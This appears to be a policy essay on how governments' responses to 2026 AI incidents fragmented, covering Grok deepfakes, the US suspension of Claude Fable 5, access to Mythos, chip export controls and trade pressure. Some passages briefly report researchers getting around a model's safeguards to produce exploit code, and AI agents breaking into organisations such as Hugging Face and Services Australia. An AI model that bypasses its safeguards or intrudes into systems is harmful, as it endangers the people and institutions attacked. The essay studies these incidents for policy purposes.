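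Just Security's argument is more convincing for the separate app and website. Fewer outsiders could see what people made there, several regulators lacked power over them, and the company could satisfy one country by restricting only that country's users. The British limits on pornographic images are an example. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such material was still on Grok's platform. Pressure worked best where the harm was public and the company found it simplest to change the product for everyone.

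The response was fragmented in that the orders mostly had the same aim but came too late and left too much out. The governments could have divided the work. Malaysia and Indonesia could block the whole service, Ofcom and the Commission could demand internal records, and American authorities could take the developer to court at home. If they had agreed in the first days of January on a common demand covering the app and website as well as X, the company would have found it harder to fix only the part that everyone could see. Better coordination would not have solved everything, since it could not have given Ofcom legal power over a chatbot that British law did not cover.

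### When it pays to wait for a partner

A sensible government may still act alone if it doubts that its partner will join a shared measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint measure is worth 4 to the government if its partner joins and 0 if not, while acting alone is worth 2. If *p* is the probability that the partner joins, the joint measure is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 50%.

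Suppose that waiting for the partner's answer lowers the payoff by 1, because the harm continues in the meantime. The joint measure is then worth 4*p* − 1, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 75%. A government that thinks its partner is 70% likely to join should therefore act alone. If the partner makes the same calculation, both act alone and get 2 each, although together they would have got 3 each even with the delay. This can happen even if neither government is selfish or badly informed. If waiting lowers the payoff by 2, it is no better than acting alone, even when the partner is certain to join.

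The example assumes that a failed joint measure leaves the government with nothing. In the Grok case, a government could still have imposed its own block after a joint measure failed. If acting alone late is still worth 2 and waiting subtracts 1, the average value of trying for a joint measure is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − 1. This is more than 2 if *p* is above 50%, so the option to act alone later lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. In a faster crisis, such as an attack on hospitals, a late measure may be worth almost nothing, which would put the threshold back close to 75%.

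Temporary national measures can therefore help cooperation. Malaysia described its block as a precaution while the legal process continued, and could lift it once X responded. A government that stops the harm at home for a few days can negotiate with less to lose from delay. This works only if the temporary measure does not undermine a joint response. A country that blocks a chatbot leaves others free to do the same, unlike one that seizes a supply they share.

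Standing arrangements between governments have to change the two quantities in the example, the cost of waiting and the probability that a partner will join. Halving the cost of waiting from 1 to 0.5 lowers the original threshold from 75% to 62.5%. Governments can do this by knowing in advance whom to call and agreeing on a first demand that each can make under its own law. In January 2026, their first demand could have been that xAI switch off edits of real people everywhere, on X and on Grok's own services, while regulators investigated. Just Security proposes a rapid-response network of AI institutes for such cases.

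Raising confidence in a partner is harder, because a regulator often cannot promise a result. Ofcom has to hear X's side before it rules, so it could not have promised Malaysia a finding against the company. But Ofcom could have promised to demand answers from X within a day and to say immediately which parts of Grok it had no power over. This modest promise is more useful than a broad commitment to cooperate, because the partner can believe it and plan around it.

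Virginia and Oregon did something similar in November. According to Libnanews' *Grok*, they coordinated their approach and filed on the same day in separate courts, each under its own consumer law. They were able to act together despite their different laws, but they had ten months to prepare and neither had to persuade a foreign government.

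## How national-security handling divides governments

Handling an AI incident as a matter of national security can divide governments in four ways. It limits who may see the evidence, and it gives some countries more access to a technology than others. It can lead to bans on foreign suppliers, which other states may answer with bans of their own. It can also lead a government to blame a rival for a hazard they share. The regulators who dealt with Grok mostly cited published laws and gave X a chance to reply. Security authorities often act faster and explain less, and a foreign government may have nowhere to appeal.

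### What the word "security" changes

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe this shift in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their theory of securitisation, a leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as the nation, and claims the right to take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. If the audience accepts this, the issue becomes a security issue and the leader can take those measures. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real, so it can explain an overreaction and a justified emergency equally well.

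The theory directly predicts that governments will use emergency powers at home. It also implies narrower cooperation abroad when a single nation is to be protected, because foreigners are then not among those protected and can start to look like part of the threat. Britain's use of an anti-terrorism law against an Icelandic bank in 2008 fits both predictions. The second prediction is weaker when leaders describe a danger to several countries at once.

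Adding the word "security" to an institution's name changes little by itself. When Britain's AI Security Institute took its present name in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team for criminal misuse, but the name brought no emergency powers. When the institute showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, other countries asked to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Two months later, the United States used a legal power that treats citizens and foreigners differently, and the results were very different.

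### Secret evidence: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of approved organisations could use it, for defensive work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular advanced model.

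The government had required Anthropic to exclude foreigners from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime, foreign customers could still use Anthropic's older models. Few of them can have depended on a three-day-old model, but the same order against an established model could have disrupted hospitals and banks.

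Officials have good reasons to keep such evidence secret, since criminals could use a working method for getting around a model's safeguards. But in this case even the developer received very little evidence. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the evidence as only verbal. The company had to work out which report officials probably had in mind.

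That report came from researchers at Amazon. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including weaker ones and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result. If the results are correct, the order kept foreigners away from an ability they could get elsewhere. Otherwise, foreign governments needed a warning about flaws in software that they may also have been using.

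Either way, other governments could not check. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so it would have been well placed to judge the Amazon method. Several days after the order, the European Commission was still working out its practical effects. As in the Medicare case, a short notice without the technical details would have helped other governments.

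European officials objected that the order treated them as foreigners. A Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's terms, a foreign audience had rejected the American government's claim of a threat, but the government didn't need that audience's consent.

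The European debate then moved away from the supposed weakness in Fable 5. Gitta Kutyniok, a researcher in Munich, called for joint European investment in AI, modeled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with the leading American models and preferred contracts for access, backed by credible trade threats. Both plans aim to protect Europe from decisions in Washington, and either could make it safer in the long run, but neither helps anyone deal with the flaw that the order was meant to address.

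### Access by nationality

Americans regained access to the models first. The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June, while foreign organisations that had been approved to use it were still waiting on 30 June. The US also sought priority in government testing. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

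An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This makes sense for a government that considers only its own country's exposure, but it can deny allies time to prepare for the same attackers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the two companies released several new models on 22 September. If the companies complied with the request, American defenders got a head start, but attackers could start using the models before Britain's testers had studied them.

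Export controls on chips create more lasting divisions between countries. On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to close a loophole in its existing limits. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres in other countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from a restricted country more than a set amount of computing power. Restricted countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rule covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any restricted country.

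The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit equals roughly 760 of these chips, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Large AI data centres hold tens of thousands of chips, so renting a few per cent of a data centre's chips to a Chinese company can be enough to require a licence.

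The rule also covers chips already in use. If a data centre in an allied country takes on a large Chinese customer, its operator may need American permission to use its own equipment for that customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has this power. The bureau had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had backed a bill to extend its authority.

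Under a further restriction, shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers them more likely than usual to be diverted to someone else. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. A Malaysian company in Johor therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor there can receive without one.

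This is narrower than the plan it formally replaces, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put the whole world into three tiers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* counts 18 countries in the top tier. India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier and faced national limits on computing power, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The US government never enforced the rule, which would have divided the EU by placing Poland in a lower tier than Germany.

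Chip controls could make it risky to report an AI crisis. Suppose a data centre in Thailand finds that a Chinese customer's agent has been breaking into banks. Reporting the break-ins could also reveal that the centre had rented out more computing power than is allowed without a licence. BIS has said it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, including by restricting imports from them, so the Thai government would have its own reason to handle the matter quietly. There is no documented case of this, and the rule is too new for one. A promise not to use incident reports as evidence of export violations would make reporting less risky.

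The controls can also help in an emergency. Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check their customers, including who owns them. If a dangerous model were running in an unknown location, those records could help investigators find its operator and have the chips disconnected. The records would be more useful if the host country could also see them. Malaysia was already planning to make data centres disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

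Other countries have a harder time knowing which risks Washington will tolerate. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 somewhat older chips to companies with Chinese ties. Together, those chips have over 1,100 times the computing power that now requires a licence when a Chinese company rents it abroad. The approved sales may not all have been completed, and Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. But Brazil's government could reasonably wonder why its companies became a security concern while Washington was licensing sales to China on that scale.

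### Bans on foreign suppliers

A government may ban a foreign AI product because it fears that the supplier's home state could use the product to collect data or interfere with important systems. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a chatbot that performed nearly as well as its best American competitors. Within weeks, authorities in several countries imposed restrictions on DeepSeek, but they had different reasons and restricted different things.

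| Authority | Measure in 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January: order to stop processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about how DeepSeek used the data |
| Taiwan's digital ministry | 31 January: ban for government agencies and critical infrastructure | Data could reach China |
| State of Texas | 31 January: ban on state government devices | Chinese access to data and infrastructure |
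| Australia's Department of Home Affairs | 4 February: removal from federal government devices | A foreign government could demand the data |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | 15 February: halt to new downloads, lifted on 28 April | Breaches of privacy law |
| Czech government | 9 July: ban in the public administration | Chinese authorities could obtain the data |

China's foreign ministry replied on 6 February that the government had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally. It accused other countries of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. The ministry promised to protect Chinese companies' rights but did not announce an equivalent ban, which would have had little effect because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China.

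DeepSeek could fix the problems raised in the privacy cases. South Korea, for example, allowed downloads again after the company changed its privacy policy. A security ban is harder to end because it usually rests on what the Chinese state could demand under Chinese law, which DeepSeek cannot change. A regulator negotiating changes also keeps a contact inside the company, which would be useful if the product later caused an incident.

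Still, the DeepSeek restrictions are weak evidence that supplier bans fragment a crisis response. Australia's restriction on its own officials' phones did not put people in New Zealand at risk. Banning the app also did not affect private copies of DeepSeek's main models, whose weights the company had published.

Computer chips provide a better example of a ban that may have been retaliation. The United States imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. In May 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The regulator cited network security and did not call the ban retaliation, so the connection to the US controls is a plausible inference. It published no details of the alleged flaws, so other countries that used Micron's chips could not tell whether they had a security problem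 or the ban was part of a trade dispute.

Restrictions on suppliers can also disrupt the technical contacts needed in an emergency. In 2019, American rules led an international forum of cyber-response teams to suspend the Chinese company Huawei. AI developers could face similar restrictions. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions if they stole American technology by "distillation", or training one model on the outputs of another. Güldoğan (2026), in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, reports that he also mentioned the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technical knowledge. If a listed company's model were causing harm, an American engineer might need a licence to send the company unpublished details of the fault.

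### Blaming a rival

After President Trump's visit to China in November, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originated in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A claim like this gives voters a simple account of the danger and supports a policy the government already wants.

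The claim is false as stated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Services Australia came from OpenAI, and even the Chinese-linked espionage group used Anthropic's Claude Code.

A weaker claim could be true, namely that most deliberate attacks use privately run copies of Chinese models. Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their strongest models, and criminals can run copies that no developer monitors. Governments would need to know if most attacks were carried out this way, but showing it would take figures on which models attackers use, and Bessent's reported remarks contain none.

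A wrong attribution misdirects investigators. If staff at Services Australia had started from Bessent's premise, they would have searched their logs for a Chinese model and considered an American company's agent an unlikely cause. A wrong attribution can also discourage reporting in the accused country. A Chinese developer that discovered a break-in by its own agents would know that disclosure could support Washington's accusation and perhaps bring sanctions, so staying silent would look safer, even if the same fault threatened developers everywhere.

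Chinese commentators have responded to related accusations by questioning American motives. When Bessent raised the distillation claims in July, Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation called them a sign of anxiety about China's progress. He said they would complicate technological cooperation, according to *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Zhou was answering a charge of copying, not of cyberattacks, but neither the accusation nor his reply would help a third country trace a break-in.

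Outside investigators may be unable to settle such a dispute. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' confidential weights. An accused developer might therefore be unable to clear itself without revealing trade secrets.

But the accusation did not end cooperation between the two governments. In the same interview, Bessent said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Ten days earlier, he had confirmed plans for the direct channel on AI incidents that the two governments announced in September, according to the newspaper's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

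The military agreement has less weight than a signed text. VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Bessent said in May that the United States could hold such talks because it was ahead. Cooperation on those terms might not survive if the United States lost its lead.

### When security handling helps

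The strongest argument for the security channel is speed. The Commerce Department's order took effect on the day Anthropic received it, whereas Ofcom needed nine months just to gather its evidence on Grok. If Fable 5 really had been about to help criminals attack power stations, an 18-day suspension would have done little harm by comparison, even to the foreigners it excluded.

Security agencies can also judge technical evidence that most ministries cannot. While the Fable 5 order was in force, Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which the company says blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. The Commerce Department's AI testers examined the safeguards before and after the change. The filter also refuses more harmless programming requests, but a security agency's work with the developer gave users in every country the same safer version.

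Close allies can repair a division quickly. Britain had regained early access to American models by 12 October, about three weeks after the press reported the request to withhold them. British ministers had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Britain could offer one of the world's best AI testing teams and a long history of sharing intelligence. Most affected states have neither. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that even Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

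Security handling is therefore most likely to contain a crisis when the countries at risk already share secret information and the measure targets a specific flaw or attacker. It is more likely to divide governments when the victims are outside that group, when the measure selects people by nationality, or when officials blame a rival before investigators know the cause. Measures also do less damage when the company can fix the problem that prompted them, which a supplier banned for its nationality cannot do. The Fable 5 order did much less damage than it might have because the developer could repair the alleged weakness and the government then lifted the controls.

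Officials can also share a judgement without sharing the evidence behind it. After the suspension, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a common scale for rating methods of getting around safeguards. Each method would be scored on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. An American agency could give Kenya the four scores and keep the method secret. Kenya would still have to trust the scores, which would be easier if a tester from a third country had confirmed them.

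Deciding whom to warn is harder while an attack is still under way, because even a warning without details can alert the attacker that investigators are watching. Telling only a few governments for the first few days may then protect more people than telling everyone. If the agency decides to wait, it can limit the harm to other countries by setting a date for the wider warning at the same time, and by moving that date earlier if the attack spreads to a country that hasn't been told.

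## How commercial interests divide governments

Choosing which customers get a new product first is usually a business decision, but when the product can find security flaws in a bank's or a hospital's software, that choice also determines which countries can repair their systems first. Companies can also change or withdraw a product in one country. Governments compete for investment and fear American tariffs if they enforce their rules against American companies.

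### Who could use Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, could use it. Nobody has published a full list of members, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) give totals and a few names.

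The remaining sources are press reports. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) covers British banks, and The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026) covers euro-area banks. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) covers ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) gives the number of American organisations cleared in June.

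| Recipient | Access to Mythos models in 2026 | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | Eleven launch partners from 7 April; more than 100 US organisations cleared for Mythos 5 on 26 June | Anthropic; press |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos Preview in April; did not get Mythos 5.1 in September | Press; the institute's director |
| British banks | Told on 16 April to expect access within a week | An Anthropic executive |
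| Euro-area banks | Still without access on 25 May | Press; European Central Bank |
| Infrastructure operators and software suppliers | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries admitted from 2 June, subject to security checks | Anthropic, without names |
| ENISA | Offered access in late May; testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, without Mythos 5.1 | European Commission |
| US public bodies | Some agencies by late April; verified cyber defenders offered Mythos 5.2 on 30 November | Press; Anthropic |

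All eleven launch partners for Anthropic's Mythos model are American. Britain's institute was the only foreign body on the first access list, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Unnamed sources said in April that banks elsewhere in Europe expected to get access within days or weeks. Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted every institution to have the model, partly to keep competition fair.

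A month later the European Central Bank (ECB) called the banks it supervises to an emergency meeting. It supervises 111 of the largest banks, including local subsidiaries of American banks that already had Mythos. The ECB asked the American banks to share what they had learned, so it was relying on private banks to pass useful security knowledge to their competitors. ENISA got access to Mythos 156 days after the April announcement, and by then Anthropic had released a newer version to American organisations only.

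### Who decided

Anthropic chose the first members. It estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect many people with few licences, but it favours global suppliers. Kenya has about 55 million people, so even a system that everyone in the country depended on would fall short of that figure. Kenyans would still benefit from repairs to Windows or Cisco's network equipment, but software written for a Kenyan ministry would have to wait.

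In late April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. Officials were concerned about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own use. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) cites an official who confirmed the opposition, but the reasons come from unnamed sources. It is unclear from either article whether European banks were among the 70. Payment Expert (2026) blames Washington for shutting them out, which is plausible but unproven.

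Anthropic says its larger expansion in June followed several weeks of work with the US government, among others. Ten days after the expansion, the export-control order gave Washington a formal veto. Under the partial release, the commerce secretary permitted supply to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Techzine reported that some Glasswing members could still use the older Mythos Preview while the order was in force.

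US government agencies were not guaranteed access to Mythos either. In June, agency technology chiefs told Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get the model (*Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June and announced 101 days later that ENISA was testing the model. The 18-day order explains only part of that wait. Foreign access stayed uncertain after the order ended, but the two sides were also arguing over the type and scope of access. They had yet to settle what access to EU systems Anthropic would receive in return, and European officials had good reason to be careful about that.

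The Mythos case is weaker evidence of commercial selfishness than it first appears, because Anthropic gains nothing by turning away banks that would pay, unless it lacks the computing power to serve them. It is stronger evidence that one company and its home state can decide the order in which other countries get help, without having to explain their choice to any of them.

### What OpenAI offered instead

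In this case, competition partly closed the gap in access. In May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and the EU's member states to offer help with cyber defence. OpenAI then offered European banks GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert describes as a close substitute for Mythos. OpenAI had a commercial motive, because it could win customers that its rival was unable to serve.

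OpenAI also split access to its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, vetted defenders can get fuller functions through a programme called Daybreak, whose members were to get the model first. Britain's institute tested Astra before the release, and ENISA was testing it by 11 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

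OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists more recipients: NATO's communications agency, the French, German and Polish cyber agencies, and Ukraine's digital ministry. The statement refers to "cyber models" in general, so it does not establish that every recipient had Astra's restricted functions. It also describes results that outsiders can check. Poland's cyber-response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the manufacturer fixed the flaws for every customer. ENISA and the EU's own cyber-response team used several companies' models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers examined 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

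Permission to use a model is also of little use to an agency that cannot pay for it. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month of OpenAI's models. At Mythos Preview's launch price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, that volume would cost at least $7.5 million a month. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for Glasswing members and others, and its latest Mythos model costs $8 per million input tokens. Even at that price, the same volume would cost at least $2.4 million a month. A small country could spend less by using far fewer tokens, but it would find fewer flaws as a result.

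### Products that differ by country

A company that dislikes a national rule can put pressure on the government by withdrawing its product and inconveniencing voters. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 because a new law would have made it pay publishers. Later that month, wildfires forced about 20,000 people to leave Yellowknife, and Canadians could not share news articles about the fires on either platform. The government asked Meta to lift the block during the emergency. Meta refused, saying that people could still reach official pages and use its tool for telling friends they were safe. An AI developer in a similar dispute could withdraw a service that a country's hospitals need during a crisis.

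A withdrawal can also weaken security directly. Apple offers a setting that encrypts stored data so that even Apple cannot read it. In February 2025, after the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access, the company stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain but kept it available elsewhere. Apple could not confirm the order because British law forbids companies to reveal one.

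Licence restrictions tend to hinder legitimate users more than criminals. In 2024 Meta published the weights of its Llama 3.2 models, but the licence for the versions that process images excluded companies based in the EU. A European security firm that wanted to study these models' weaknesses had to consult its lawyers, while a criminal in Europe could ignore the licence.

National versions can be useful. When Italy's privacy regulator moved against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service only in Italy and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy controls. Users elsewhere kept access while the company and the regulator negotiated. But a company may fix a fault only where it is forced to, as X's limits on Grok's images in Britain suggest.

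### Competing for investment

Governments that want AI companies to build data centres and open offices have a reason to avoid having the strictest rules in their region. If Thailand alone requires costly safety checks, it bears the whole loss when an investor picks Malaysia instead, while the safety benefits spread to every country that uses the model. Each government can therefore prefer a common rule and still refuse to be the first to adopt it.

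Most of the evidence that commercial interests divide governments comes from lawmaking rather than emergencies. France and Germany, which both had domestic AI companies to protect, successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the most general models. Wilkinson and colleagues cite this in a Chatham House paper, and add that Britain's government promised an AI law but then concentrated on attracting American investment. They also find that middle powers have lost interest in strict rules because they worry about being cut off from the best models. That worry looks reasonable after Mythos, and a country hoping to join Glasswing might hesitate to fine Anthropic.

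Companies reinforce these fears. The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to about $175 million. Lobbying budgets show how much companies want to influence a rule, but they are weak evidence of whether companies succeed.

Malaysia has attracted a great deal of data-centre construction, yet it was among the first countries to block Grok. Blocking one chatbot put little investment at risk, and Grok's images had outraged the public. Competition for investment probably matters more when the company is a large local employer or the harm is still uncertain.

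### Trade and visa threats

A trade threat shifts the cost of a rule onto businesses it doesn't cover. If the United States answers a fine on a social network with a tariff on cars, carmakers start lobbying against the fine. The regulator may be legally independent, but the ministers who set its budget and powers have to listen to the carmakers.

| Date | American pressure | What the target did |
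|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | President Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's 3% tax on large digital companies | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| By August 2025 | US officials pressed Britain over its secret order to Apple | Britain gave up access to Americans' data; the press later reported a new order covering only British users |
| August to December 2025 | Threats of tariffs over digital rules, and of restrictions on named European companies | The EU fined Google €2.95 billion in September and X €120 million in December |
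| December 2025 | Visa bans on former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation | The Commission opened its Grok investigation in January |
| January 2026 | A member of Congress threatened sanctions if Britain blocked X over Grok | Ofcom opened its investigation, but Britain did not block X |

Canada gave way completely, but its case was unusual because a tax is easy to cancel and the first payments were due the day after the announcement. The EU's fines show that a large bloc can hold out, at least once a case is nearly finished. Britain's answer over Apple divided people by nationality, much as the Fable 5 order had. Washington protected its own citizens, while British users had to deal with their own government.

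Washington barred several campaigners, including Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The ban did not silence his organisation, which within weeks published its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had made. The effect of the threat from Congress on Britain is less clear. X restricted Grok within days of the threat, which removed the main reason for a block, and nobody can tell whether ministers would otherwise have imposed one.

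Completed cases also give too hopeful a picture because they leave out the investigations that officials never opened. The Chatham House paper lists fear of an American backlash, industry pressure and a wish for growth as causes of the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness. The Commission took two years to reach its decision against X. Some of that time went on ordinary legal work, but no file records how much went on concern about Washington's reaction. To issue an emergency order to an American developer, officials would have to overcome the same concern within hours.

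### What a company gains by keeping quiet

A developer that has found a dangerous fault must also consider how a warning could harm the company. Its first statement can become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers want to check every word. Confidentiality agreements can stop other people from speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the press reported this, OpenAI released them from the promise.

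A company has more to lose from bad news when it is planning a share sale. Yahoo's security staff knew within days that hackers had stolen users' data in late 2014, but the company told the public only in September 2016, after it had agreed to sell its main business to Verizon, an American telephone company. Once this and a second breach were known, Verizon cut the price by $350 million. The US securities regulator later fined Yahoo's successor $35 million for the delay, a tenth of the price cut.

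AI companies have much more at stake. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 For Advanced Coding* (2026) reports that the company was expected to begin marketing its shares the next day at a value of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion. If bad news cut a $1.2 trillion value by 5%, the owners would lose $60 billion, while the largest fine for a single violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

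Securities law, by contrast, encourages disclosure. Investors can sue a company that left an important fact out of its offering documents, and a listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material. There is also no sign that Anthropic hid anything to protect the value of its shares. In June, The Business Times was already describing the company as bound for the stock market, and a month later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

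Customers can also speed up warnings. Under European data law, a company that processes personal data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay. A hospital in Brazil could write a similar duty into its contract with an AI supplier and extend it to faults that involve no personal data. But a hospital with a small legal department may have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

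Companies may also promise to inform one government before others. In the settlement that ended the Fable 5 controls, Anthropic agreed to notify US officials of significant misuse and of ways around its safeguards, and to give them its reports on attackers before publication. This could speed up the American response. Other governments need equivalent promises, or an agreement that the United States will pass the warnings on.

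### The case for leaving it to companies

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update worldwide after 78 minutes, sooner than any group of governments could have agreed on an order. But many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so hospitals and airlines spent days repairing them by hand. A worldwide correction stops new damage at once, but local staff must still repair the existing damage, which takes longer in poor hospitals.

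There is also a strong argument for staged access, because the risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that have the model. Suppose each organisation that gets a dangerous model has a 1% chance of letting it leak, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39% with 50 organisations (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 87% with 200. The real figures are unknown, but Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Giving the model to every government in April would probably have given some attackers access too.

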